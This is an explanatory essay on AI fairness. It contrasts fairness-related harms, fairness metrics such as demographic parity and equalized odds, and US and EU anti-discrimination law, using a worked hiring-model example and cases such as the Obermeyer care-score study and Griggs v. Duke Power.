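# Fairness-related harms and legal discrimination in AI fairness work

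## One hiring tool described in terms of harm, metrics and law

Researchers and engineers in AI fairness study how AI systems affect different groups of people, and what developers can do when a system is worse for some groups than for others. Much of their work concerns systems that help decide who gets something, such as a loan, a place in a care programme or a job interview. Hiring is a standard example, and surveys reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) found that more than 80% of US employers, and nearly all Fortune 500 companies, use AI tools for it.

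Anti-discrimination law applied to hiring long before employers used such software. It forbids employers from treating people worse because of certain traits, such as race or sex, and in many countries it also limits neutral rules that leave one group worse off without good reason. Fairness researchers borrowed some of the law's ideas and terms, but many of them ask a different question from the one a judge asks.

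The maintainers of Fairlearn state that difference most clearly. Fairlearn is an open-source Python library, with teaching material, that began at Microsoft in 2018. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) approach AI fairness through fairness-related harms, meaning negative effects on groups of people. They hold that AI fairness is related to anti-discrimination law but distinct from it, so they avoid legal terms in the project's documentation.

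*Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025), a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, makes a similar distinction. It lists a hiring tool that excludes candidates by birth year under "illegal". It lists a tool that filters candidates by how near they live to work, and so excludes people of color, under "unfair", its heading for conduct that is typically legal.

### The tool and its results

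Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a type of job, 600 from men and 400 from women. A screening model sorts the applications, and recruiters see only those it advances. It advances 300 of the men and 152 of the women.

The model is a classifier, a function that takes recorded facts about a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In the usual notation, $X$ stands for the recorded facts (here work history, education and answers on a form) and $h(X)$ for the label, with 1 for "advance" and 0 for "turn down". The symbol $Y$ stands for the true answer that the developers want the model to predict, such as whether the applicant would do the job well.

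A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable label. The rate is 50% for men (300 of 600), 38% for women (152 of 400) and 45.2% for all applicants. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a selection rate ratio of 0.76.

Calculating these rates requires knowing which applicants are men and which are women. The column of data that holds this information is called the sensitive feature. In Fairlearn's user guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the name means that designers should be sensitive to this feature when they assess fairness. The feature need not be private (one of the guide's examples is whether someone is a native speaker of a language) or legally protected. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, use the term more narrowly, only for data that represent a legally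 protected ground, and note that such data may be missing or inferred from other data.

Fairlearn's main tool for splitting an evaluation by group takes the true labels, the model's predictions and the sensitive feature, divides the data by group, and computes the same measure for each group. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. The overall figure of 45.2% would have shown nothing unusual about the screening model, but the split shows a gap of 12 percentage points between groups.

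The evaluation uses the sensitive feature, but the model may never have had access to it. The model's results can still differ between groups because other columns carry some of the same information. For example, women may have spent more years out of work than men on average, in which case a model that marks applicants down for time out of work will mark down more women.

### The result as a possible allocation harm

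Fairlearn's guide defines unfairness by a system's impact on people, not by its cause or anyone's intent. A system can cause what the guide calls an allocation harm when it withholds opportunities, such as the chance to be seen by a recruiter. If women had advanced at the same rate as men, 200 of them would have reached a recruiter instead of 152.

The selection rates alone are not enough to tell whether those 48 lost places amount to a harm, or how serious it is. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* sets out four steps: identify the types of harm, identify the groups that might suffer them, quantify the harms, and compare them across the groups. The figures above cover the last two steps for one type of harm and one way of grouping the applicants, but they are little help with the first. If a recruiter reviews the rejected applications a week later, the loss may be a short delay.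 But if the model's decision is final and a dozen large employers use the same model, a woman it rejects may be shut out of most jobs in her trade.

Fairlearn's style guide, *How to talk and write about fairness in AI*, tells contributors to look beyond the groups that the law protects and warns that considering each group separately can obscure harms. Suppose 280 of the 400 women are under 40, and the model advances 140 of them but only 12 of the 120 older women. The selection rate is then 50% for younger women, the same as for men overall, and 10% for older women. The 38% rate for women overall hides this difference, so anyone who relied on it to help "women" could spend the effort on applicants who had no disadvantage.

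The choice of what the model predicts can also cause harm. A company's database doesn't record whether an applicant would do the job well, so developers substitute something measurable, such as past managers' ratings. Fairlearn's guide traces many harms to this kind of substitution. If past managers underrated women, a model could predict the ratings perfectly and still underrate women.

This inquiry covers the tool's consequences and the setting in which it is used. It requires conversations with recruiters and applicants as much as computation, and it may lead to a changed model, a changed hiring process or, as Weerts and colleagues allow, a decision not to deploy the system.

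### The result as a violated fairness criterion

A fairness criterion is a mathematical condition on a model's outputs across groups. The one that concerns selection rates goes by the name of demographic parity. With $A$ for the sensitive feature, it requires

$$E[h(X) \mid A = a] = E[h(X)] \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

Since $h(X)$ is either 1 or 0, its average within a group is that group's selection rate, so the condition is that every group's selection rate equals the overall rate. Here the group rates are 0.50 and 0.38 and the overall rate is 0.452, so the model violates the criterion. Two standard measures of the size of the violation are the demographic parity difference, which is the highest group rate minus the lowest (0.12), and the demographic parity ratio, which is the lowest divided by the highest (0.76).

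To assess demographic parity, the company does not need to know what happened to applicants after selection. It does need a large enough sample, because demographic parity is a condition on the whole population from which applicants come, and these 1,000 are a sample of it. If men and women had the same underlying selection rate, fewer than one sample in a thousand would show a gap this wide. With only 50 applicants, the same percentages would be weak evidence of a difference. The company also needs to decide how large a departure from parity matters, since even a ratio of 0.99 strictly violates it.

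Then comes the choice of criterion, and for some criteria the company must know $Y$. Equalized odds, another common condition, requires that the model advance the same share of qualified men as of qualified women, and likewise the same share of the unqualified. The selection figures cannot settle whether it holds. Both of the following cases fit them exactly:

| | Men | Women, case A | Women, case B |
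|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 120 | 200 |
| Qualified and advanced | 240 (80%) | 96 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Unqualified and advanced | 60 (20%) | 56 (20%) | 32 (16%) |
| All advanced | 300 (50%) | 152 (38%) | 152 (38%) |

In case A, the model satisfies equalized odds, and the gap in selection rates arises entirely because a smaller share of the women are qualified. In case B, women and men are equally qualified, but the model rejects 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.76 in both cases.

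Telling the cases apart is harder in practice than the table suggests. A company learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, so $Y$ is missing for everyone the model turned down. Someone would have to assess a sample of the rejected applicants by hand, and that assessment could also be biased. The mathematics also doesn't determine which criterion to use. According to Fairlearn's guide, conflicting criteria reflect different understandings of fairness, and people have to decide which one suits the situation.

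### The result as a fact that might begin a legal claim

A lawyer for one of the rejected women would ask what the same 0.76 helps to prove. The main US federal statute on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate impact, one of the legal theories under it, covers neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, lays out the statute's three steps for such a claim.

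The applicant must first show that a particular employment practice causes the unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller unequal effect.

The selection rates bear only on the first step. They fall below the 80% threshold in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), below which federal agencies generally flag a group's selection rate, but a flag does not establish illegal discrimination. The lawyer needs to know whether the gap came from the model's scoring, the company's choice of cut-off, or a degree requirement added to the form. The employer needs evidence that the scores are related to the job. Both sides will want to know whether another tool, or the same tool with a different setting,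 would have selected equally good candidates with a narrower gap.

In European Union law too, a statistical disparity is not necessarily discrimination, as Grazioso and colleagues explain, but it may establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The employer then has to prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment.

How much the American employer must show is in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that a practice need only rationally serve a valid business purpose, and that the existing federal guidelines on the subject are unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Office's opinion does not amend Title VII or eliminate private or state-law claims. A claimant could therefore still use the 0.76 to start a case, though what would have to be shown next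 is less settled than it was a year ago.

### What the wording changes for developers, applicants and courts

An engineer who writes that women advance at 0.76 times the rate of men is reporting a measurement. If the engineer writes that the model may cause an allocation harm, a colleague will expect somebody to look into the effects. "Disparate impact" is a term of US law, so if the engineer writes that the model has a disparate impact, opposing counsel could quote the statement as a concession, even if the engineer only meant the ratio.

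*Mobley v. Workday* is a proposed class action alleging discrimination in the applicant screening that Workday, a large maker of personnel software, does for employers. Workday does not employ the applicants, but the court accepted that it could count as the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Workday calls the claims false and says its testing confirms that its tools "do not harm protected groups", a phrase that combines the language of harm with that of discrimination law.

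The name of a test can also affect whether anyone runs it. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion may complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias. A company that compares selection rates only as a legal precaution has to reconsider when the legal advice changes, while one that wants to find out whom its tool disadvantages still has a reason to compare them. However, no statute requires the second company to act on what it finds.

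A rejected applicant's loss can be called a "harm" whether or not any law covers it, but that label gives her no right to a remedy. A legal claim might give her one, if she knows enough to bring it. There have been few lawsuits so far, and experts have said one reason may be that many applicants do not know when employers use AI software, according to the Reuters report republished by Claims Journal. The metric is the least informative of the three about her own case. The model turned down 248 women and would have turned down 200 at the men's rate, but she cannot tell from the ratio whether she is among the other 48.

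Much of what a court decides has no counterpart in a fairness assessment. In June 2026 Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday case, let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history. She also held that California law could cover applicants outside California because the alleged conduct took place at the company's headquarters in the state. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it, so she did not decide whether the software put those applicants at a disadvantage.

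## What a fairness-related harm is

Weerts and colleagues define fairness-related harms as "negative impacts for groups of people", such as those defined by race, gender, age or disability status. Microsoft's *Fairlearn whitepaper* (2020), an early description of the toolkit, focused on allocation harms and quality-of-service harms. The later definition covers any negative impact, but according to Fairlearn's guide, the software still suits those two harms best because they are the easiest to measure.

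An impact is negative only in comparison with some alternative, and the definition does not specify which one. It also does not require that one group fare worse than another. That requirement comes from the purpose of a Fairlearn assessment, which is meant to identify the groups a system may affect "disproportionately". A fairness-related harm therefore involves two comparisons. Some people end up worse off than they would have been under some alternative, and this happens more often, or does more damage, in one group than in others.

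### The 2017 keynote and paper

Weerts and colleagues credit the idea to Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who gave a keynote at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2017. According to the abstract of her talk, *The Trouble with Bias*, the definition of bias varies by discipline. In statistics, it means a systematic difference between a sample and a population, while in law it means a judgment based on preconceptions instead of facts. A system can be unbiased in the statistical sense and still produce a result that is biased in the legal sense. Crawford's working definition of bias, according to a write-up by the publisher Packt, is "a skew that produces a type of harm".

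Crawford divided those harms into two kinds. A system does allocative harm when it withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, as when a bank's software keeps denying mortgages to women. According to Gizmodo's account of the talk, *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, a system does representational harm when it helps keep a group in a lower social position because of its members' identity. Representational harm can occur even if nobody loses a resource. Allocation happens at a particular moment and is easy to count, whereas the way a system depicts a group affects attitudes slowly and is hard to formalise.

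One event can involve both representational and allocation harms. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up ads for criminal background checks. The ads associate Black people with crime, which is a representational harm. If an employer looks up an applicant, sees such an ad and rejects the applicant because of it, that is also an allocation harm.

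Also in 2017, Crawford, Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented "The Problem With Bias" at a conference of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing. Crawford's publication list gives its subtitle as "Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning". Other papers soon used this distinction, including *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019). Wallach later co-wrote the Fairlearn whitepaper.

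Quality of service was not a separate category of harm in 2017. Crawford discussed camera software that wrongly detected blinking in Asian faces under "recognition", one of her representational harms. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) credits the term "quality-of-service harm" to the Fairlearn whitepaper. The separate category lets engineers record that a product fails for a group without first having to show that the failure lowers the group's standing in society.

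### Allocation harm: scores for extra medical care

The hiring tool's possible harm was an allocation harm, a category that also covers how resources and information are allocated. Fairlearn's assessment page adds the word "unfairly" to the definition, which makes it circular. Weerts and colleagues instead add that these harms can significantly affect people's lives, and they give an example from American healthcare.

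Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software scores patients to help decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

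The researchers compared patients' health with the scores the software had calculated from the previous year's insurance claims. Black patients were, on average, sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

The developers used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, and the score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a selection in which sicker Black patients below the threshold replaced healthier white patients above it, until no such swaps remained. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

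The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the result, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers built a version that predicted chronic conditions as well as costs, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. That figure comes from recorded data and doesn't show how many hospitals changed their scores or whether more Black patients received help.

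The case also bears on a stronger claim from Crawford's keynote, reported in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), that biases that cause representational harm lie at the root of every allocative harm. Here the immediate cause was a difference in spending, and the software did not depict Black patients at all. Crawford could reply that attitudes towards Black patients help explain why they receive less care. That may be true, but the developers could correct the score without knowing whether it is.

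### Quality-of-service harm: face analysis

A quality-of-service harm can occur when a system works less well for one group than for another, even if the system doesn't give out or withhold anything. The standard example is from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at the photographs that developers commonly used for testing. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of another, so a product could score well on either while failing often on darker faces. They then assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by gender and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use. The products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared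 with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the original test had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. These figures describe products from 2017 and 2018 and do not show how current ones perform.

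How much a wrong label matters depends on how it is used. A shop that counts visitors by gender may do little damage by miscounting, but a woman has a real grievance if an automatic door stays shut because it mislabelled her. Perfect scores on this test would not have removed every complaint, because the products recognised only two genders. Shelby and colleagues cite a user who found it frustrating that such apps got "integral parts of my identity wrong". They class this as a representational harm, specifically that of denying people the chance to identify themselves.

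### Representational harms

Fairlearn's style guide lists three other kinds of harm. *Stereotyping* perpetuates fixed beliefs about a group, for example when a search engine completes a half-typed question about the group with a stereotype. Positive stereotypes count too, because they create expectations of people based on outward characteristics. *Denigration* is the use of offensive or degrading labels, as when Google Photos tagged Black people as gorillas. *Over- or under-representation* means showing a group too much or too little in some role. An image search for "CEO" once returned almost only men, and one for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of Black women.

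The user guide's list has *erasure* in place of denigration and representation. A system erases a group when it behaves as if the group or its works did not exist. In the guide's example, a search engine leaves out the Native American site of Cahokia when asked for historical sites near St. Louis.

Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks to organize such lists. They kept allocation, quality of service and representation as main types, and added interpersonal harms, such as stalking and loss of privacy, and harms to society, such as misinformation and pollution. They found 14 kinds of representational harm and reduced them to six: stereotyping groups, demeaning them, erasing them, alienating them, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as facts of nature.

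Researchers still classify the same event differently. When speech recognition fails on someone's dialect and the speaker has to talk differently to get a response, Shelby and colleagues call the extra effort a quality-of-service harm. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies the same experience as erasure. Definitions of erasure also differ. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026), it means giving a group the symbols of another, usually dominant, group, while failing to show the group at all is a separate form of omission. By that definition, Fairlearn's Cahokia example would be an omission, not an erasure.

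Another confusion is between a system's output and its effect on people. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using a distinction from the philosophy of language, between an act performed in words and the effect of that act. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and the effect may be that someone passes the salt. The paper treats stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts that a system performs in words, and the harm as an effect of those acts. That harm is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or resources than others.

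They define each act by how it groups people:

- A stereotyping statement treats a group's members as alike and different from outsiders, and makes some trait a mark of real membership.
- A demeaning statement sets a group apart in a way that disempowers it, but proposes no mark of real membership.
- An erasing statement flattens real differences, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

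This separation affects how researchers can measure harm. An earlier taxonomy by Su Lin Blodgett counted people's reduced ability to take part in public debate as a harm. Corvi and colleagues point out that this is an effect, which researchers can't measure from a system's output alone, and recommend studying people's behaviour over time. But they also hold that entrenchment happens when a system generates the output. If so, a stereotyping sentence does harm by definition, even if nobody reads it, and researchers don't need evidence about people to establish the harm. Jennifer Chien and David Danks avoid this result by defining representational harm in terms of people's psychological states, such as stress or their feelings about their own identity, but those are much harder to observe.

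Most existing measures assess only a system's output, not its effects on people. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) connects 104 measures from earlier work to representational harm, and some of them count how often protected groups appear in a system's results. A low count indicates a hazard, in this case the omission of a group, but doesn't show whether the omission hurts anyone. Most studies before *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested one kind of bias with one task. That paper compares nine kinds across several tasks and finds that stereotyping depends on the task.

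These problems have become more pressing as more systems generate text and images. For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South looked for failures in image generators. The most common failure was erasure, such as replacing a regional object with its nearest Western equivalent. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, asked for a "bride in Indian marriage" and got only images of North Indian ceremonies. The researchers count this as stereotyping, though a South Indian could also call it erasure.

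### The four steps of an assessment

Suppose a company plans to caption its meetings with speech recognition and follows Fairlearn's four steps to check it for fairness-related harms.

Staff whom the captioning software misunderstands may have to repeat themselves or change how they speak, and colleagues who rely on the captions may miss what they said. These are quality-of-service harms, and they could lead to an allocation harm if managers later use the transcripts to judge who contributed. The company can learn most of this only by asking people how they will use the captions.

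The company should name the groups that the system could harm. These include groups defined by race and gender, and for speech the guide also suggests regional dialects, non-native speakers and combinations of groups. Some features, such as skin tone or strength of accent, vary continuously, and the way an assessor divides them into bands can hide a problem. The company should also include people who never speak into the system. Deaf employees read the captions, so a test that sorts errors only by speaker would leave them out.

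The company could quantify the harm with the usual measure, word error rate, which is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words. It might find the rates that Shelby and colleagues report from earlier research, 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The measure is only useful if it tracks the harm. It counts a missing "um" and a missing "not" equally, so the company might also ask readers whether they understood the discussion.

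**Compare.** Here the assessor has several options, and they can give different impressions. The difference between the groups is 16 percentage points. Compared with the overall rate, the result depends on who talks most. If Black employees speak a tenth of the words, the overall rate is 0.206, close to the white rate, and Black employees are 14.4 points above it. The assessor can also ignore the gap and look at the worst-off group alone, which Fairlearn recommends reporting when the aim is to guarantee everyone a minimum quality. The corresponding fairness criterion is called bounded group loss:

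$$E[\text{loss}(Y, f(X)) \mid A = a] \le \zeta \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

Here $f(X)$ is the system's output, the loss measures how wrong it is, and $\zeta$ is the largest average loss the assessor will accept for any group. If the company sets the limit at a word error rate of 0.10, the captions fail for white employees too.

This last step needs care when groups are small. In a worked example on Fairlearn's assessment page, one group has a false positive rate of 100% because the model wrongly gave the positive label to the only two people in the group who should have had the negative one.

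### Harm, bias and unequal numbers

"Bias" and "harm" overlap, but neither implies the other. The care-management score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost, so a check of costs alone would have found little bias, yet its use kept sick people out of a programme they needed. Conversely, a badly biased model harms no one if nobody uses it. Metcalf (2019), in *Translation Tutorial*, also argues for a firm distinction between unfairness and bias. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, found that people use "unfairness", "bias" and even "discrimination" for several distinct concerns about image-tagging software. Fairlearn mostly avoids the word "bias", for reasons related to the debate over the harm framing.

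Unequal selection rates did not show whether the hiring tool did any harm, and in other cases they can make a tool seem to favour the group it disadvantages. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients made up about 12% of the people and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the score selected them at roughly 1.6 times the rate of white patients. But Black patients had 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average, against 1.2 for white patients, so a score that tracked health would have selected many more of them.

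If the captions got 40% of words wrong for every group of speakers, the company would have a bad product but, on the face of it, no fairness-related harm. Similarly, many of the interpersonal and societal harms that Shelby and colleagues list, such as privacy violations and environmental damage, become fairness-related only when they fall more heavily on some groups. Harm can also be unequal when error rates are equal. A hearing employee who sees a garbled caption can listen to the speaker, but a deaf colleague may have no other way to follow what is said.

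### Worse off than whom, or than what?

Every claim of harm needs a baseline, a situation in which the people concerned would have been better off. The care-management score is a good case for testing possible baselines because the research includes figures for some of them.

One possible comparison is with **another group**. Black patients did better than white patients on selection rates alone, but worse than white patients *of similar health*. Weerts and colleagues use the second comparison when they cite the study. Holding health equal is a choice, and it is easy to defend here because the programme exists to help people with complex health needs. People disagree much more about what makes two applicants for a job or a university place similar.

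Another weakness of comparing groups is that making the better-off group worse off also closes the gap. If the hospital cancelled the programme, Black and white patients would be treated equally, but no Black patient would be better off. Making one group worse off doesn't help meet a minimum standard such as bounded group loss, but the assessor has to set the minimum.

A second candidate baseline is **no system**, which could mean no programme or the same programme without the software. If there had been no programme, the score left nobody worse off, because a patient who missed out on a place would not have had one anyway. That comparison seems to miss what was wrong with the score. If the programme had run without the software, doctors would have chosen the patients. We can't tell from the study whether they might have chosen better or worse, because the hospital scored everyone in the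 programme's pool. No system is still the right baseline for a hospital deciding whether to use a score at all. It also works well for systems that take something away, such as fraud software that freezes a customer's account.

The remaining candidate is **a better system**. Of every 1,000 patients the score selected automatically, 177 were Black. In the researchers' simulation of a better system, 465 would have been Black. By that standard, Black patients lost 288 places per 1,000 because of the score. This comes closest to the complaint most people would make, that the hospital had places to give and gave them to healthier people.

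Deciding which better system to use for comparison is difficult. A fairer standard is a system the developers could have built with the data and methods they had, because every real system harms somebody when compared with the best one anyone can imagine. The manufacturer's revised score is good evidence of what was possible, because it removed most of the bias by changing what the software predicted. Some bias remained, so the harm relative to that version is somewhat smaller than 288 places.

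Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, set a similar requirement for language software, where there are no places to count. They argue that to show that a summary of a meeting erases someone's contribution, an assessor must describe an alternative summary that would have been better. The assessor must also identify the information that the summary should reflect, since a summary can't erase a fact that was never in the source. Finally, the assessor must justify calling the alternative better, which Liu and colleagues do by pointing to social or historical patterns that the system ought not to repeat, such as a habit of overlooking what women say in meetings. People who disagree about those patterns will disagree about whether the summary did any harm, even if they agree on what it left out.

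## What discrimination means in law

Any claim of harm needs a baseline, and in discrimination cases statutes and earlier judgments settle much of that choice. They fix which traits count, which areas of life the rules cover, and who has to prove what. The law also recognises two kinds of complaint. One is that an employer, lender or landlord treated a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The other is that a rule that applies to everyone shuts out more of one group than of another, without a good enough reason. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact, while European lawyers call them direct and indirect discrimination and draw the line between them somewhat differently.

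### Disparate treatment and intent

Title VII forbids employers to refuse to hire a person "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A claimant who alleges disparate treatment must prove that the characteristic was a reason for the decision. Lawyers call this requirement intent, although the employer need not dislike anyone. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to contribute about 15% more than men for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. The Supreme Court held the practice unlawful because the statute protects individuals, and many women die sooner than the average man.

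The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose the company had given its screening model each applicant's sex, and the model lowered women's scores because women in the training data had left their jobs sooner than men. Showing that the pattern was real would not help the company much.

Knowing that a rule will hurt a group is different from intending that harm. Massachusetts once gave military veterans preference for civil service jobs, when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislators almost certainly knew this would hurt women. But in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a case under the Constitution, the Supreme Court upheld the preference because the legislators had adopted it in spite of that effect, not because of it.

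Few employers admit to a discriminatory reason, so claimants usually rely on circumstantial evidence. Under a method that dates from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a rejected applicant typically shows that she was qualified and that the employer kept seeking applicants after rejecting her. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and she must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext.

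Because a model has no motives, the inquiry concerns the motives of the people who build or use it. If a manager had the model count years out of work in order to keep mothers out, that is disparate treatment, even though the rule does not refer to sex. If the developers included years out of work because it seemed to predict performance, and nobody thought about women, a disparate treatment claim will probably fail, however wide the gap between men and women.

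The protection also covers everyone. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the extra burden that some lower courts had placed on claimants from majority groups. So if a company lowered the cut-off score only for women to close the gap in its selection rates, it would risk a claim from the men it rejected.

### Disparate impact from *Griggs* to the 1991 statute

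Disparate impact began as the Supreme Court's reading of Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had segregated its jobs by race. It required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs, and it introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the requirements existed were doing the work well without meeting either one.

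The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but still ruled against the company. It held that Title VII also covers practices that look fair but work as "built-in headwinds" for a group, unless the employer can show that the practices relate to job performance.

Eighteen years later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a more sceptical Court narrowed the doctrine. The case concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most people in the other jobs were white. An appeals court had ruled that this contrast was enough to start a case. The Supreme Court disagreed, because an employer that had to answer for every imbalance in its workforce might protect itself with quotas. It required claimants to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. It also decided that an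 employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, after which the claimant had to prove that the justification was inadequate.

In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the ruling on justification, kept the requirement to identify a practice, and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A lawyer for a woman rejected by the screening model would follow the three steps that come from this statute, and each has its own difficulties.

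Causation is hard to prove when a practice has many parts. The statute lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A claimant might argue that this covers a score that combines hundreds of columns. Engineers can often remove one column and run the model again, however, so an employer could reply that the parts are separable and that the claimant should have separated them.

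The second step is difficult because Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity". Evidence that the screening model predicts managers' ratings would help the employer, but the employer might also have to show that the ratings reflect how well people do the job.

At the third step, the claimant proposes a substitute practice, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose that without the column for time out of work, the model would have advanced 276 men and 176 women. The total is still 452 applicants, but the selection rates are 46% for men and 44% for women, instead of 50% and 38%. If the new group is as capable as the old one and the company refuses to change the model, the company can lose the case even though the original version was job related.

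A claimant who wins on disparate impact alone can get back pay and an order to stop the practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows those only for intentional discrimination.

Other statutes have different rules. In 2005, the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, but employers can defend themselves by showing a reasonable factor other than age. The Americans with Disabilities Act bans selection criteria that screen out disabled people without adequate justification. Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, private claimants can sue only for intentional discrimination.

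### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

British legislators borrowed the idea behind *Griggs* for the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, and European Community law developed a similar rule in cases about equal pay. The European Union's main definitions of discrimination are now in directives, which member states have to put into national law.

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on a protected ground. It does not require intent, as the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) shows. The council let people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free at its pool. Peter James and his wife were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because pension age depended directly on sex and Mr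 James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

A software developer can choose a criterion that correlates with a protected characteristic without intending to discriminate. If the two match exactly, a European court may find direct discrimination without considering motive. If the match is loose, as with years out of work, the claim is more likely to be for indirect discrimination.

Employers and businesses have few ways to justify direct discrimination, and statistical accuracy is not generally one of them. EU legislation on goods and services once let member states permit insurers to charge men and women different premiums if reliable data supported the difference. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in *Test-Achats* (2011) because it had no time limit and so worked against the legislation's aim of equal treatment. Age is the main exception. The employment directive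 lets states allow even direct age distinctions, such as a compulsory retirement age, if they serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has an objective justification. The words "would put" deliberately include hypothetical disadvantage. A claimant may use statistics, but the directives do not require them or set a numerical threshold.

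Objective justification is a proportionality test. The practice must pursue a legitimate aim, be an appropriate way to achieve that aim, and be necessary, meaning that no less harmful way would achieve it. Courts sometimes also ask whether the disadvantage is out of proportion to the benefit.

The Court of Justice considered this test in *CHEZ* (2015), a case from Bulgaria. In a mostly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ had fixed its meters six or seven metres up on pylons, where customers could not read them. Elsewhere it put them no higher than 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma herself, complained. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting safety were legitimate aims, and that high meters might serve them. But the Bulgarian court had to consider whether other measures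 would work as well, and whether it was fair to treat the whole district this way when many residents had not tampered with their meters. The Court added that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with ethnic origin, for instance because it assumed that Roma customers were the ones who stole electricity.

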